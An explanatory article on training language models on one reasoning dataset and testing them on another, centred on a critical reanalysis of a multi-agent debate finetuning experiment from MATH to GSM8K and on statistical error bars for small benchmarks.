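# Training a reasoning model on one dataset and testing it on another: from competition mathematics to grade-school word problems

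## What it means to train on one reasoning dataset and test on another

Cross-dataset zero-shot transfer is how well a language model performs on one collection of problems (the target dataset) after further training on a different collection (the source dataset), with no training on the target. A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another.

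Models are more often tested on problems held back from the dataset they were trained on. Those problems share their writers, wording and answer format with the training problems, so a high score can come from habits that fit only that dataset. Testing on a different dataset removes some of this advantage. Computer vision researchers made this argument before it became common in work on reasoning. In *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019) trained networks to judge depth from single photographs and tested them on six datasets not used in training. They argued that this was a more faithful proxy for real-world performance than testing on another part of the same data.

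For reasoning, much of the work uses mathematics, because a program can check a final answer. Two datasets come up again and again.

### MATH and GSM8K

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus. Difficulty levels run from 1 to 5 within each subject, so a level 2 precalculus problem can be harder than a level 2 prealgebra problem. Each problem has a written solution that ends in a boxed answer.

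In one short problem, Tom has one red marble, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different groups of two he can choose. Two yellows make one group, and there are six ways to pick two different colours from the four, so the answer is 7. Treating all six marbles as distinct gives 15, which is wrong because the yellow ones are interchangeable. The arithmetic is trivial, and the difficulty is in seeing how to split the cases. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. Scores ranged from 40%, for a student who disliked mathematics, to 90%, for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

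*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems commissioned from human writers. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The solution takes three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each. The problems don't require a clever idea, but the solver has to read the story correctly and get every intermediate number right.

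Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, but one of the three sample problems they print has such an error. Tina buys 36 sodas and six people drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of them, which leaves 14. The reference solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number drunk and gets 11. Because of such errors in the test set, a model that reasons correctly would score slightly below 100%.

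### Finetuning, by imitation and by reward

A language model first learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Finetuning trains the model further on a chosen and usually much smaller dataset, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In this literature, the base model is the model before the finetuning under study, and it has often already had a good deal of other finetuning.

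Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate worked solutions, which can come from people, as in GSM8K, or from a stronger "teacher" model. Training adjusts the weights to give each successive token of a solution a higher probability, which means reducing the sum of −log p(next token | problem, solution so far). No term in that sum depends on whether the final answer is right, so the model picks up the layout and phrasing of the solutions along with their mathematics. The written steps still matter a great deal. When Cobbe and colleagues finetuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give GSM8K answers without steps, its accuracy was 5.2%, compared with 20.6% when it was finetuned to write the steps.

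Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only the problem and its final answer. The model writes its own solutions, a program checks where each one ends up, and the training makes the successful ones more probable. Most of the studies here use a variant named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper substitute for an older method that needed a second network to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. GRPO takes its yardstick from the model's other attempts at the same question. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 of them in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the score

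$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *G* is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which is still how *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets it up, and suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training then raises the probability of the tokens in the first kind and lowers it for the second, with limits on how far one update can move the model and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy.

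If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The useful problems in a source dataset are therefore the ones the base model gets right only some of the time. The reward can also depend on format. DeepSeek-AI added a second reward, weighted equally with the one for correctness, for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags.

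*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent" for a copy of one language model, finetuned or not, that plays a particular role. Generation agents propose solutions, and critic agents revise them after reading what the others wrote. The copies then choose the final answer by majority vote. This procedure is known as multi-agent debate. "Agent" has a narrower meaning in these studies than in most current writing on AI, where it usually refers to a system that browses, runs code or otherwise acts on its own. Much of what follows starts from the paper's experiment with agents finetuned on MATH and tested on GSM8K.

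### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

In the first meaning, "zero-shot" describes the prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) call a test zero-shot when the model gets a plain-language instruction and no worked examples, and few-shot when the prompt includes a handful of examples. The model's weights stay fixed in both cases.

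In the second meaning, zero-shot describes the training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and Ranftl and colleagues both use the word for generalization to datasets that were not used in training, which is also what it means in "cross-dataset zero-shot transfer".

Whether a model was trained on the test dataset is independent of whether its prompt contains solved examples. A model finetuned on MATH and tested on GSM8K with eight solved GSM8K problems in its prompt is zero-shot by training and few-shot by prompt. A model finetuned on GSM8K and given a GSM8K question without solved examples is zero-shot by prompt only. Papers do not always specify which sense of "zero-shot" they mean, and Brown and colleagues called "zero-shot transfer" potentially ambiguous as early as 2020.

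Neither sense guarantees that the target problems are new to the model. "Unseen" in a transfer experiment means absent from the finetuning data, but the problems may still have been in the pretraining data. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many MATH problems are on a public website, and Cobbe and colleagues put all of GSM8K online in 2021. The training data of any model pretrained on web text collected since then may include the test problems and their solutions. Image recognition had the same problem years earlier. In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) found that some published zero-shot results were flawed because the networks had been pretrained on the test categories.

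Subtracting the base model's score partly corrects for contamination, since solutions the base model already remembers raise both scores. But finetuning on the source dataset might make remembered solutions easier to produce, and the resulting gain would look exactly like transfer. Researchers have built separate tests for such contamination.

### Measuring transfer

Write A(*model*, target) for a model's accuracy on the target dataset. The basic quantity is the transfer gain:

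$$\text{transfer gain} = A(\text{source-trained}, \text{target}) - A(\text{base}, \text{target})$$

A gain means more next to what training on the target would have achieved. For that the experimenter needs a target-trained baseline, a comparison model finetuned on the target dataset's own training problems. Two further quantities follow:

$$\text{gap} = A(\text{target-trained}, \text{target}) - A(\text{source-trained}, \text{target})$$

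$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A(\text{source-trained}, \text{target}) - A(\text{base}, \text{target})}{A(\text{target-trained}, \text{target}) - A(\text{base}, \text{target})}$$

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) call the last formula Supervision Gap Recovered in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, where easy problems are the source and hard ones are the target. It is 0% when training on the source doesn't improve performance on the target, and 100% when it improves performance as much as training on the target does.

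Suppose a base model solves 50% of the target problems. After finetuning on the source, it solves 62%, while a copy finetuned on the target solves 70%. The transfer gain is 12 points, the gap is 8 points, and source training gives 12/20, or 60%, of the gain from target training.

Both subtractions are valid only if every model was tested under the same conditions. Suppose that, in the invented example, the 62% came from three copies of the source-trained model voting, while the base model answered once. If three copies of the base model would have reached 58% by voting, then 8 of the 12 points come from voting and the transfer gain is only 4. Training methods also need to be comparable, since a source-trained model can beat the target-trained baseline simply because the baseline was trained with a weaker method.

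The share recovered is also very sensitive to small score differences when target training adds little. If a base model scores 90% and a target-trained one scores 92% (again, invented numbers), a source-trained score of 91% gives a share of 50%, and a score of 93% gives 150%. In such cases, the raw gain is usually safer to quote.

Testing on a whole field rather than one dataset requires pooling the gains from several benchmarks. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) averages the differences in accuracy on each benchmark, weighted by the number of answers each contributed. Large benchmarks therefore dominate the average, which can hide a loss on a small one.

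### How source and target can differ

MATH is harder than GSM8K and covers topics, such as geometry and number theory, that GSM8K mostly leaves out. Its competition problems tend to need a trick or a well-chosen division into cases, while GSM8K problems require reading a story accurately and doing a series of arithmetic steps. MATH answers may be fractions or algebraic expressions inside a box, while GSM8K answers are plain numbers. Because the datasets differ in all these ways at once, a positive transfer gain from one to the other does not show which differences the model handled.

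Competition mathematics and grade-school word problems are at least the same subject. Other experiments change the subject too, training models on mathematics and testing them on code, medicine or law. Hu and colleagues classify tasks by type of reasoning. They call mathematics and code "structured", with definite logical steps and exact syntax, and legal or financial questions "unstructured", requiring judgement about incomplete or conflicting information. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) sort their test tasks into mathematics, other reasoning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

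The meaning of a gain also depends on the direction of transfer. When a model trains on hard problems and is tested on easy ones, the training data already covers most of what the test requires, since a competition solution also involves multiplying, adding and keeping track of intermediate results. The model has practised those operations, so a gain may only reflect fewer careless errors. When a model trains on easy problems and is tested on hard ones, the test requires skills that the training data doesn't cover. For example, nothing in the cookie problem prepares a model to notice that three yellow marbles are interchangeable. If accuracy on the hard problems still rises, either the base model already had the ability and the easy problems brought it out, or the model is combining simple skills in a way it was not taught.

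Easy-to-hard transfer, unlike hard-to-easy transfer, could also reduce the need for labeled hard problems, which are expensive to label and often labeled incorrectly. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain from hard data, though they count worked examples in the prompt as a form of finetuning. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a much less optimistic conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They sorted problems into ten bands of difficulty, finetuned models on one band at a time, and found that the benefit shrank as the test problems became easier or harder than the training problems, sometimes until the model did worse than with no finetuning.

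Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "hard". Kordi and colleagues rated each problem by how thousands of language models had done on it, and these ratings often differ greatly from human ones. The correlation between a problem's number of reasoning steps and its difficulty for models is 0.49 in GSM8K and −0.08 in MATH. Going from MATH to GSM8K is "hard to easy" overall, but the dataset a problem comes from is not a reliable way to tell which of two individual problems is harder.

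### Why the experiments use small models

The strongest models have little left to gain on either dataset. Hu and colleagues describe recent models as near-expert on both, and list both as the easier part of their own mathematics tests. They cite a score of 100% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2025, a competition of the kind that supplies MATH's level 5 problems. Much smaller models also do well. Huan and colleagues used RL on mathematics alone to raise a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 60.4% to 87.8% on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had projected that, if the trends of the time continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach even 40% on MATH.

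A model that already solves nearly every problem in the target dataset cannot show a transfer gain, whatever it has learned. It is also hard to tell which training data produced a good score, because developers usually finetune released models on a mixture of mathematics, code and other material. A good score on code may have nothing to do with the mathematics. For a clean comparison, researchers have to do the finetuning themselves, on a model with open weights that is small enough to train several times. Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model with identical settings, one on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 coding problems and one on 40,000 questions from other fields, after removing overlap with their tests. Their base model had already had one round of reasoning training, on the output of the larger model DeepSeek-R1, so the transfer gains measure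 what 40,000 more problems added.

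## The 2025 experiment that trained agents on MATH and tested them on GSM8K

Transfer was a side question for Subramaniam and colleagues, who mainly studied how to keep a language model improving as it trains on its own successful answers. The improvement usually stops after two or three rounds because the answers become increasingly similar. They trained several copies of one model on different data so that the copies would keep producing different solutions. With this method, the accuracy of Phi-3, a 4-billion-parameter model, rose from 58.8% to 66.0% on MATH over five rounds, while a single copy stopped improving after one round and then got worse.

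The researchers also tested their MATH-trained agents on GSM8K, where the agents beat two comparison models that had trained on GSM8K itself. Most of that lead came from the way the agents took the test, so the result is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks.

### Debate without training

The agents answer by multi-agent debate. Du, Li and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), using copies of ChatGPT. In one of their examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all. One copy got 595 immediately. The other set up a wrong equation, tried some values and settled on 225. After reading the correct solution, it fixed the number of rubies but subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560.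 It reached 595 only after another exchange.

Nobody tells the copies which solution is right, so a debate can also end on a wrong answer. Du and colleagues found debates that did, as well as debates that began with every copy wrong and ended on the right answer. On 100 GSM8K problems, a single copy got 77% right, a majority vote among three copies 81%, and a debate among three copies 85%. Each debate had two rounds, the independent first answers and one round of revised answers after a single exchange, for a total of six answers per problem.

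Du and colleagues suggested that the output of debates could be used to train the original model. All five, with a sixth coauthor, carried out this idea in the 2025 paper.

### Turning debates into training data

Subramaniam and colleagues start with six copies of a base model, three as generation agents and three as critic agents. One iteration of training goes as follows:

1. Each generation agent answers all 500 training questions on its own.
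2. Each critic agent gets one generation agent's answer and a summary of what the other agents wrote, and writes a revised answer.
3. The majority vote among the revised answers becomes the label for that question, written ŷ. The true answer plays no part.
4. Each generation agent trains on its own first answers, but only those that match ŷ.
5. Each critic agent trains on its own pairs of first and revised answers, but only those in which the revised answer matches ŷ.

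Write *x* for a question, *y*₁,ₙ for the first answer from agent *n* and *y*ₘ,ₙ for its answer in the last round. The training set for generation agent *n* is then

$$D_n^G = \{(x,\, y_{1,n}) : y_{1,n} = \hat{y}\}$$

The critic's training set mixes two kinds of example, answers that changed to match the vote and answers that matched it all along:

$$D_n^{C-} = \{(x, (y_{1,n}, \dots, y_{M,n})) : y_{1,n} \neq \hat{y},\; y_{M,n} = \hat{y}\}$$

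$$D_n^{C+} = \{(x, (y_{1,n}, \dots, y_{M,n})) : y_{1,n} = \hat{y},\; y_{M,n} = \hat{y}\}$$

$$D_n^C = w\,D_n^{C-} + (1-w)\,D_n^{C+}$$

The experimenter chooses the weight *w*, the proportion of corrections in the mixture. The critic would train on no corrections if *w* were 0, and if *w* were 1 it would train only on answers that needed changing and might learn to change good ones.

Suppose that on the marble problem from MATH, whose answer is 7, agents 1 and 2 first answer 7, agent 3 answers 15, and all three answer 7 after the exchange. Generation agents 1 and 2 each gain a training example, and generation agent 3 gains none. Critics 1 and 2 each get an example of keeping an answer, and critic 3 gets an example of correcting one. If instead two agents start with 15 and persuade the third to change its answer from 7, the label is 15. The generation agents then train on the wrong solutions,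 and the critic that abandoned the right answer trains on that change as a successful correction.

Wrong labels are common when the base model is weak. The transfer test used Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Before training, debates between Mistral agents got only 18.2% of the paper's MATH test problems right. If the training problems were about as hard, roughly 90 of the 500 labels were correct. Each wrong label probably produced fewer training examples than a right one, since agents agree less often on a wrong answer, but a good part of the training data must still have been wrong.

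The agents therefore trained on MATH in an unusual sense, using its questions and Mistral's own attempts at them but never the answers or worked solutions that come with the dataset. Training this way can teach the model very little new mathematics. It can make some of the model's existing habits more common and others rarer, which might still help a lot if the base model often fails on problems it is able to solve. The training was also light, with one pass through the data and a learning rate (the setting that scales each change to the weights) of only 5 × 10⁻⁷.

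### The transfer test

The 500 MATH questions came only from difficulty levels 1 to 3, which are much easier than MATH as a whole. LLaMA-3 8B, another of the paper's base models, solved 46.8% of the test problems at those levels and 24.4% of a sample from all five levels. So the experiment tests transfer from the easier part of competition mathematics to grade-school problems.

Subramaniam and colleagues tested the trained agents on 100 randomly chosen GSM8K problems, and in an appendix on 1,000. They compared them with five other systems built on Mistral. Three of these had no further training: the base model answering once, a majority vote among three copies, and a debate among three copies. The other two had trained on GSM8K:

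- STaR uses the true answers. The model attempts each problem, and its correct solutions go into a training set. When it fails, it tries again with the true answer as a hint, and a solution that now comes out right goes in too. The model trains on the collection, and the cycle repeats until the training loss stops improving. The result is one model, which takes the test without any partners.
- Majority FT doesn't use the true answers. Several copies answer each problem, and the solutions that agree with the majority become the training data. At test time, copies of the trained model vote.

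The table gives Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, in percent. The column for 500 problems comes from the paper's main experiments, where training and test problems came from the same dataset.

| System | Trained on | 500 problems | 100 problems | 1,000 problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, one answer | – | 35.6 | 44.0 | 42.1 |
| Majority vote | – | 41.8 | 49.0 | 45.6 |
| Debate | – | 52.6 | 51.0 | 49.7 |
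| STaR | GSM8K | 45.5 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| Majority FT | GSM8K | 44.6 | 45.0 | 46.1 |
| One trained model, one answer | GSM8K | 51.2 | – | – |
| One trained model, debate | GSM8K | 55.0 | – | – |
| Full method | GSM8K | 58.4 | – | – |
| Full method | MATH | – | 54.0 | 53.0 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable, because the base model's score varies from 35.6% to 44.0% between samples, a bigger difference than most of those between methods. The appendix doesn't restate what STaR and Majority FT trained on for the 1,000-problem test, so the table is based on the assumption that it was GSM8K again.

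The MATH-trained agents scored highest in both transfer tests. Subramaniam and colleagues see this as a sign of "strong zero-shot generalization capability", since the agents beat models trained on GSM8K without ever training on it themselves.

### Most of the lead comes from debate

On the 100 problems, the MATH-trained agents beat STaR by 6 points and Majority FT by 9. But a system can pass this comparison without any training, since debate among untrained copies of Mistral also beat both, STaR by 3 points and Majority FT by 6. Debate beat both again on the 1,000 problems, and on the 500 problems of the main experiment it led them by 7.1 and 8.0 points.

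The comparison with STaR and Majority FT therefore mixes the effect of the training data with that of the test procedure. The transfer gain is the difference between trained and untrained debaters on the same problems. On the small test, trained debaters scored 54 and untrained debaters 51, a difference of three problems. On the large test, they scored 53.0% and 49.7%, a difference of 33 problems in 1,000, and whether even that is more than chance needs a statistical check. The trained agents' total lead over a single answer from the base model on the large test is 10.9 points. Untrained debate accounts for 7.6 of those points and training on MATH for 3.3.

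The two debates seem to have followed the same procedure. In the full method, the agents read summaries of each other's answers instead of the answers themselves. The paper's description of the untrained baseline refers to the same diagram, which includes the summaries. Using summaries adds 2.4 points when the agents train on GSM8K, so if the untrained debaters had gone without them, that alone could account for much of the 3.3 points.

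The paper also contains stronger GSM8K-trained models than STaR and Majority FT. To study which components matter, Subramaniam and colleagues trained a single copy of Mistral on answers that matched the result of a debate. It scored 51.2% on the 500 problems when it answered once, 5.7 points above STaR, and 55.0% when copies of it debated. Neither version appears in the transfer test. If the single-answer version had kept its 5.7-point lead over STaR on the 1,000 problems, it would have scored about 53.5%, slightly above the MATH-trained agents. This is a guess across two different samples, but it makes the claim that those agents beat models trained on GSM8K look fragile. On the project's website, Subramaniam and colleagues describe a significant improvement "over other finetuning methods", which excludes debate between models that weren't finetuned.

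### Why untrained debate does so well

Much of the apparent benefit of debate may come from extra attempts. Three agents debating for two rounds write six answers, while the majority vote in the 2025 paper uses three and the base model writes one.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debates among five agents with a plain vote on the agents' first answers, which needed fewer answers than debate. On GSM8K, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent scored 87.1%, the best form of debate 90.3% and the vote 94.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 73.9%, 81.3% and 87.3%.

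They also have a mathematical model of why exchanging answers might not help. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. On reading the other agents' answers, it adds one unit of weight for each answer it sees. Suppose an agent has weight 3 on the right answer and 7 on wrong ones, so that its belief in the right answer is 0.3, and it reads three answers from agents with the same belief. On average 0.9 of those answers are right, and its expected belief afterwards is

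$$\frac{3 + 0.9}{10 + 3} = 0.3$$

which is where it started. A particular debate can move an agent either way, but on average the exchange does nothing, and a quantity that behaves like this is called a martingale. In this model the improvement over a single agent comes from the vote. The crucial assumption is that agents count answers and don't judge the reasoning behind them. An agent that found correct solutions more persuasive than wrong ones would gain from reading them, and Choi and colleagues did improve debate by giving correct answers more influence.

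Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting, using the same number of answers for each. Across 23 small open-weight models and 100 GSM8K problems, a single agent averaged 87.9%. Three agents debating for three rounds averaged 91.2%, about the same as the 91.0% from a vote among nine independent answers. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens because agents have to reread one another's work. Debate corrected errors more often than it introduced them, and nearly all of the benefit came in the first exchange.

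It is also possible that agents benefit from a second try without seeing anyone else's answer. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that revised their own work in isolation generally did at least as well as agents that debated. On GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.0% with isolated revision and 39.3% with debate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier, however, Du and colleagues found that ChatGPT got 75% of their GSM8K problems right after reflecting on its own answers, and 77% without reflecting.

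The Mistral results don't fully fit this account. Untrained debate beat a three-way vote by 10.8 points on the 500 problems, while the three-way vote beat a single answer by only 6.2, so extra attempts alone would not seem to explain the margin. But three votes are very few for a model that is wrong more often than right, because all three answers will often differ, and the paper's voting rule then picks one at random. A vote among six, which Subramaniam and colleagues didn't run, might have closed much of the gap, or Mistral may have gained from reading other solutions.

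The fair comparison is still between the trained and untrained agents, because both debated in the same way. But the other 7.6 points probably come more from making several attempts than from agents reasoning together.

### Arithmetic worked as well as MATH

Subramaniam and colleagues also trained Mistral agents on 500 arithmetic problems and tested them in the same way on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Each arithmetic problem has the form *a* + *b*·*c* + *d* − *e*·*f*, with whole numbers no larger than 30. The solver doesn't have to interpret a story or choose a method, but does have to do the multiplications first and get all five operations right.

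The arithmetic-trained agents scored 53.3% on GSM8K, compared with 53.0% for the MATH-trained agents and 49.7% for untrained debate. Subramaniam and colleagues note that arithmetic helped even more than MATH, but the difference is three problems in 1,000, so it is safer to call the two equal.

Even equal GSM8K scores from the two kinds of training are hard to reconcile with the idea that competition mathematics taught the agents to reason better. The arithmetic questions involve no geometry, number theory or splitting into cases. If skills of that sort had carried over from MATH to GSM8K, training on MATH should have done better. Evaluating one fixed kind of expression apparently helped the agents as much as training on MATH did.

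Better calculation probably doesn't explain the gains on GSM8K. All three datasets require accurate calculation, but the agents improved at it only slightly, and the individual sums in GSM8K's word problems are mostly easier. Untrained Mistral debates got 19.6% of the arithmetic test problems right, and the full method trained on arithmetic got 22.6%. That is a gain of 3.0 points, while the same training added 3.6 points on GSM8K. Training on MATH had a similar effect, adding 4.3 points on MATH and 3.3 on GSM8K.

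These numbers fit better with a change in how the agents answer questions of any kind. Training on solutions that agree with a vote could make an agent write out its steps more consistently, give its answer in the expected form more often, or abandon fewer calculations halfway. Training the critics could make them better at choosing between conflicting solutions. Any of these changes would help on all three datasets, so equal gains don't show which one occurred. A modest improvement in calculation may also have contributed, since one slip is enough to make the answer wrong on many GSM8K problems.

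Majority FT scored 46.1% on the 1,000 GSM8K problems in the MATH comparison and 48.8% in the arithmetic comparison, while each untrained system scored the same in both. Subramaniam and colleagues presumably retrained Majority FT on arithmetic. If so, arithmetic training raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote from 45.6% to 48.8%, a gain of 3.2 points, nearly as large as the full method's 3.6 points. Majority FT has no critics and no debate, so its gain can't come from better debating. It probably comes from better individual answers.

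It would also mean that Majority FT raised GSM8K accuracy more by training on arithmetic than by training on GSM8K, which added only half a point. The arithmetic labels were also much less accurate. Before fine-tuning, Mistral's majority vote was right on 14.8% of arithmetic problems and 41.8% of GSM8K problems. It is hard to think of a skill that would transfer this way. Perhaps differences of two or three points in these experiments are mostly noise.

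### What the claim of generalization still needs

The results give some support to the authors' reading. Finetuning on a narrow set of questions can make a model worse at other tasks, but that didn't happen here. Agents trained on either dataset outperformed untrained debate, and their lead was about the same on 1,000 problems as on 100. However, the two large tests are not independent. The untrained systems' scores are identical to the last decimal, so the agents trained on MATH and those trained on arithmetic were almost certainly compared with the same run of untrained debate. If that run scored low by chance, both comparisons would overstate the benefit of training.

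"Generalization" could mean simply that training on MATH helps on GSM8K, and a gain of 3.3 points is modest evidence for that. Subramaniam and colleagues credit the capability to their method, which is a stronger claim, because it implies that training several specialized agents transfers better than simpler training does. The arithmetic results for Majority FT, if they are what they seem to be, point to simpler training transferring about as well. Several further experiments would help to decide:

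- The full method trained on GSM8K, on the same 1,000 problems. This is the proper target-trained baseline. On the 500 problems, GSM8K training took debate from 52.6% to 58.4%, a gain of 5.8 points, so the 3.3 points from MATH may be more than half of what was available. Because the samples differ, that fraction is only a rough guess.
- STaR and Majority FT trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K. Without them, there is no way to tell whether the multi-agent method transfers any better than its rivals.
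- One MATH-trained model answering once. This control could turn out in the authors' favour. Training a single model on GSM8K raised its accuracy from 35.6% to 51.2% when it answered once, but only from 52.6% to 55.0% when copies debated. Debate and training evidently correct many of the same mistakes, so the gain from MATH could be a good deal larger than 3.3 points without debate to mask it.
- The MATH-trained generation agents without trained critics. When the agents trained on GSM8K, removing the critics lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 54.8%. A similar drop after training on MATH would suggest that the agents had learned to judge solutions, which is a more interesting thing to transfer than tidier answers.
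- Training on questions with no mathematics in them. If this also added three points on GSM8K, the content of MATH would have had little to do with the result.
- Repeated training runs, and other base models. Mistral was the weakest of the paper's four base models on GSM8K and so had the most room to improve. The benefit of training on GSM8K itself, measured against untrained debate, ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-3.5 to 10.2 for LLaMA-3, and the benefit of training on MATH may vary just as widely.

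## What a test of one hundred problems can establish

On 100 GSM8K problems, the agents trained on MATH solved three more than the untrained debaters, and on 1,000 problems they solved 33 more. How much those leads mean depends on how much the scores would have changed if the researchers had drawn different problems.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a system has probability *p* of solving a problem drawn at random from a large collection. Score each problem 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is then *p*, and the variance, meaning the average squared distance from *p*, is

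$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent scores add up, so the number of correct answers on *n* problems has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Accuracy is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Nobody knows the true *p*, so researchers put the measured accuracy in its place. In large samples the chance error roughly follows a normal distribution (this is the central limit theorem), and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The usual 95% interval is therefore the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a measured accuracy of 55%:

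| Problems | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.0 | 45.2% to 64.8% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 50.6% to 59.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 51.9% to 58.1% |
| 1,319 | 1.4 | 52.3% to 57.7% |

If many researchers each drew fresh problems and computed a 95% confidence interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many problems.

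The last row covers the whole GSM8K test set, but it still has a sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in any test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary collection of similar questions. On that view, the 1,319 problems are a sample used to estimate how well the model handles grade-school word problems in general.

The formula also assumes that the problems are independent. MGSM breaks this assumption because it consists of 250 GSM8K problems translated into several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller accounted for this correlation in real MGSM results, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

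### Scores near 100%

For 98 correct answers out of 100, the formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval from 95.3% to 100.7%, which extends above the highest possible score. For 100 out of 100, it gives a standard error of zero, even though a model that solves all 100 problems could still fail on others.

Using the measured accuracy to estimate the standard error can wrongly rule out a model's true accuracy. A model whose true accuracy is 94% has a standard error of 2.4 points on 100 problems, so a score of 98 is only 1.7 standard errors above its average, which can plausibly happen by chance. But calculating the standard error from the score of 98 gives 1.4 points, which makes 94% seem too low to be the true accuracy.

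The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the spread separately for each candidate value of *p*. It contains every *p* for which the measured score lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the one that *p* itself implies. Writing *p̂* for the measured accuracy and *z* for 1.96, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

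For 98 out of 100 this gives 93.0% to 99.4%, and for a perfect score 96.3% to 100%.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for *p* before the test, and updates it with the results. The usual prior is uniform, treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* correct answers out of *n*, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*), and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 98 out of 100, that is again 93.0% to 99.4%, but the interpretation is more direct because, given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies inside the interval.

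Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods by simulation ("CLT" is the central limit theorem). They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which estimates the spread by repeatedly resampling the observed scores, also contained the true accuracy less often than intended. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one for a single model's score.

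They accept that the usual formula works for tests with thousands of questions. Their figure of 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, including those near 0 and 1, where the formula is least accurate. For 55 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 45.2% to 64.4%, almost the same as the usual one. The choice of interval therefore hardly matters for the Mistral agents, which scored around 50% on GSM8K, but it matters a lot for current models, many of which score above 90%.

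### Comparing two systems on the same problems

When two systems take separate tests, the standard error of the gap between their scores is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. This formula overstates the uncertainty when both take the same test, because a sample with many hard problems lowers both scores and changes the gap much less than either score.

Suppose systems A and B attempt the same 100 problems, with these results:

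| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A right** | 45 | 13 |
| **A wrong** | 7 | 35 |

A scores 58% and B scores 52%, a gap of 6 points. Treated as separate tests, the two scores have standard errors of 4.9 and 5.0 points, and the gap has a standard error of 7.0. A paired comparison works with the difference on each problem, which is +1 for 13 problems, −1 for 7 and 0 for the other 80. The average difference is 0.06 and its standard error is

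$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 - 0.06^2}{100}} \approx 0.044$$

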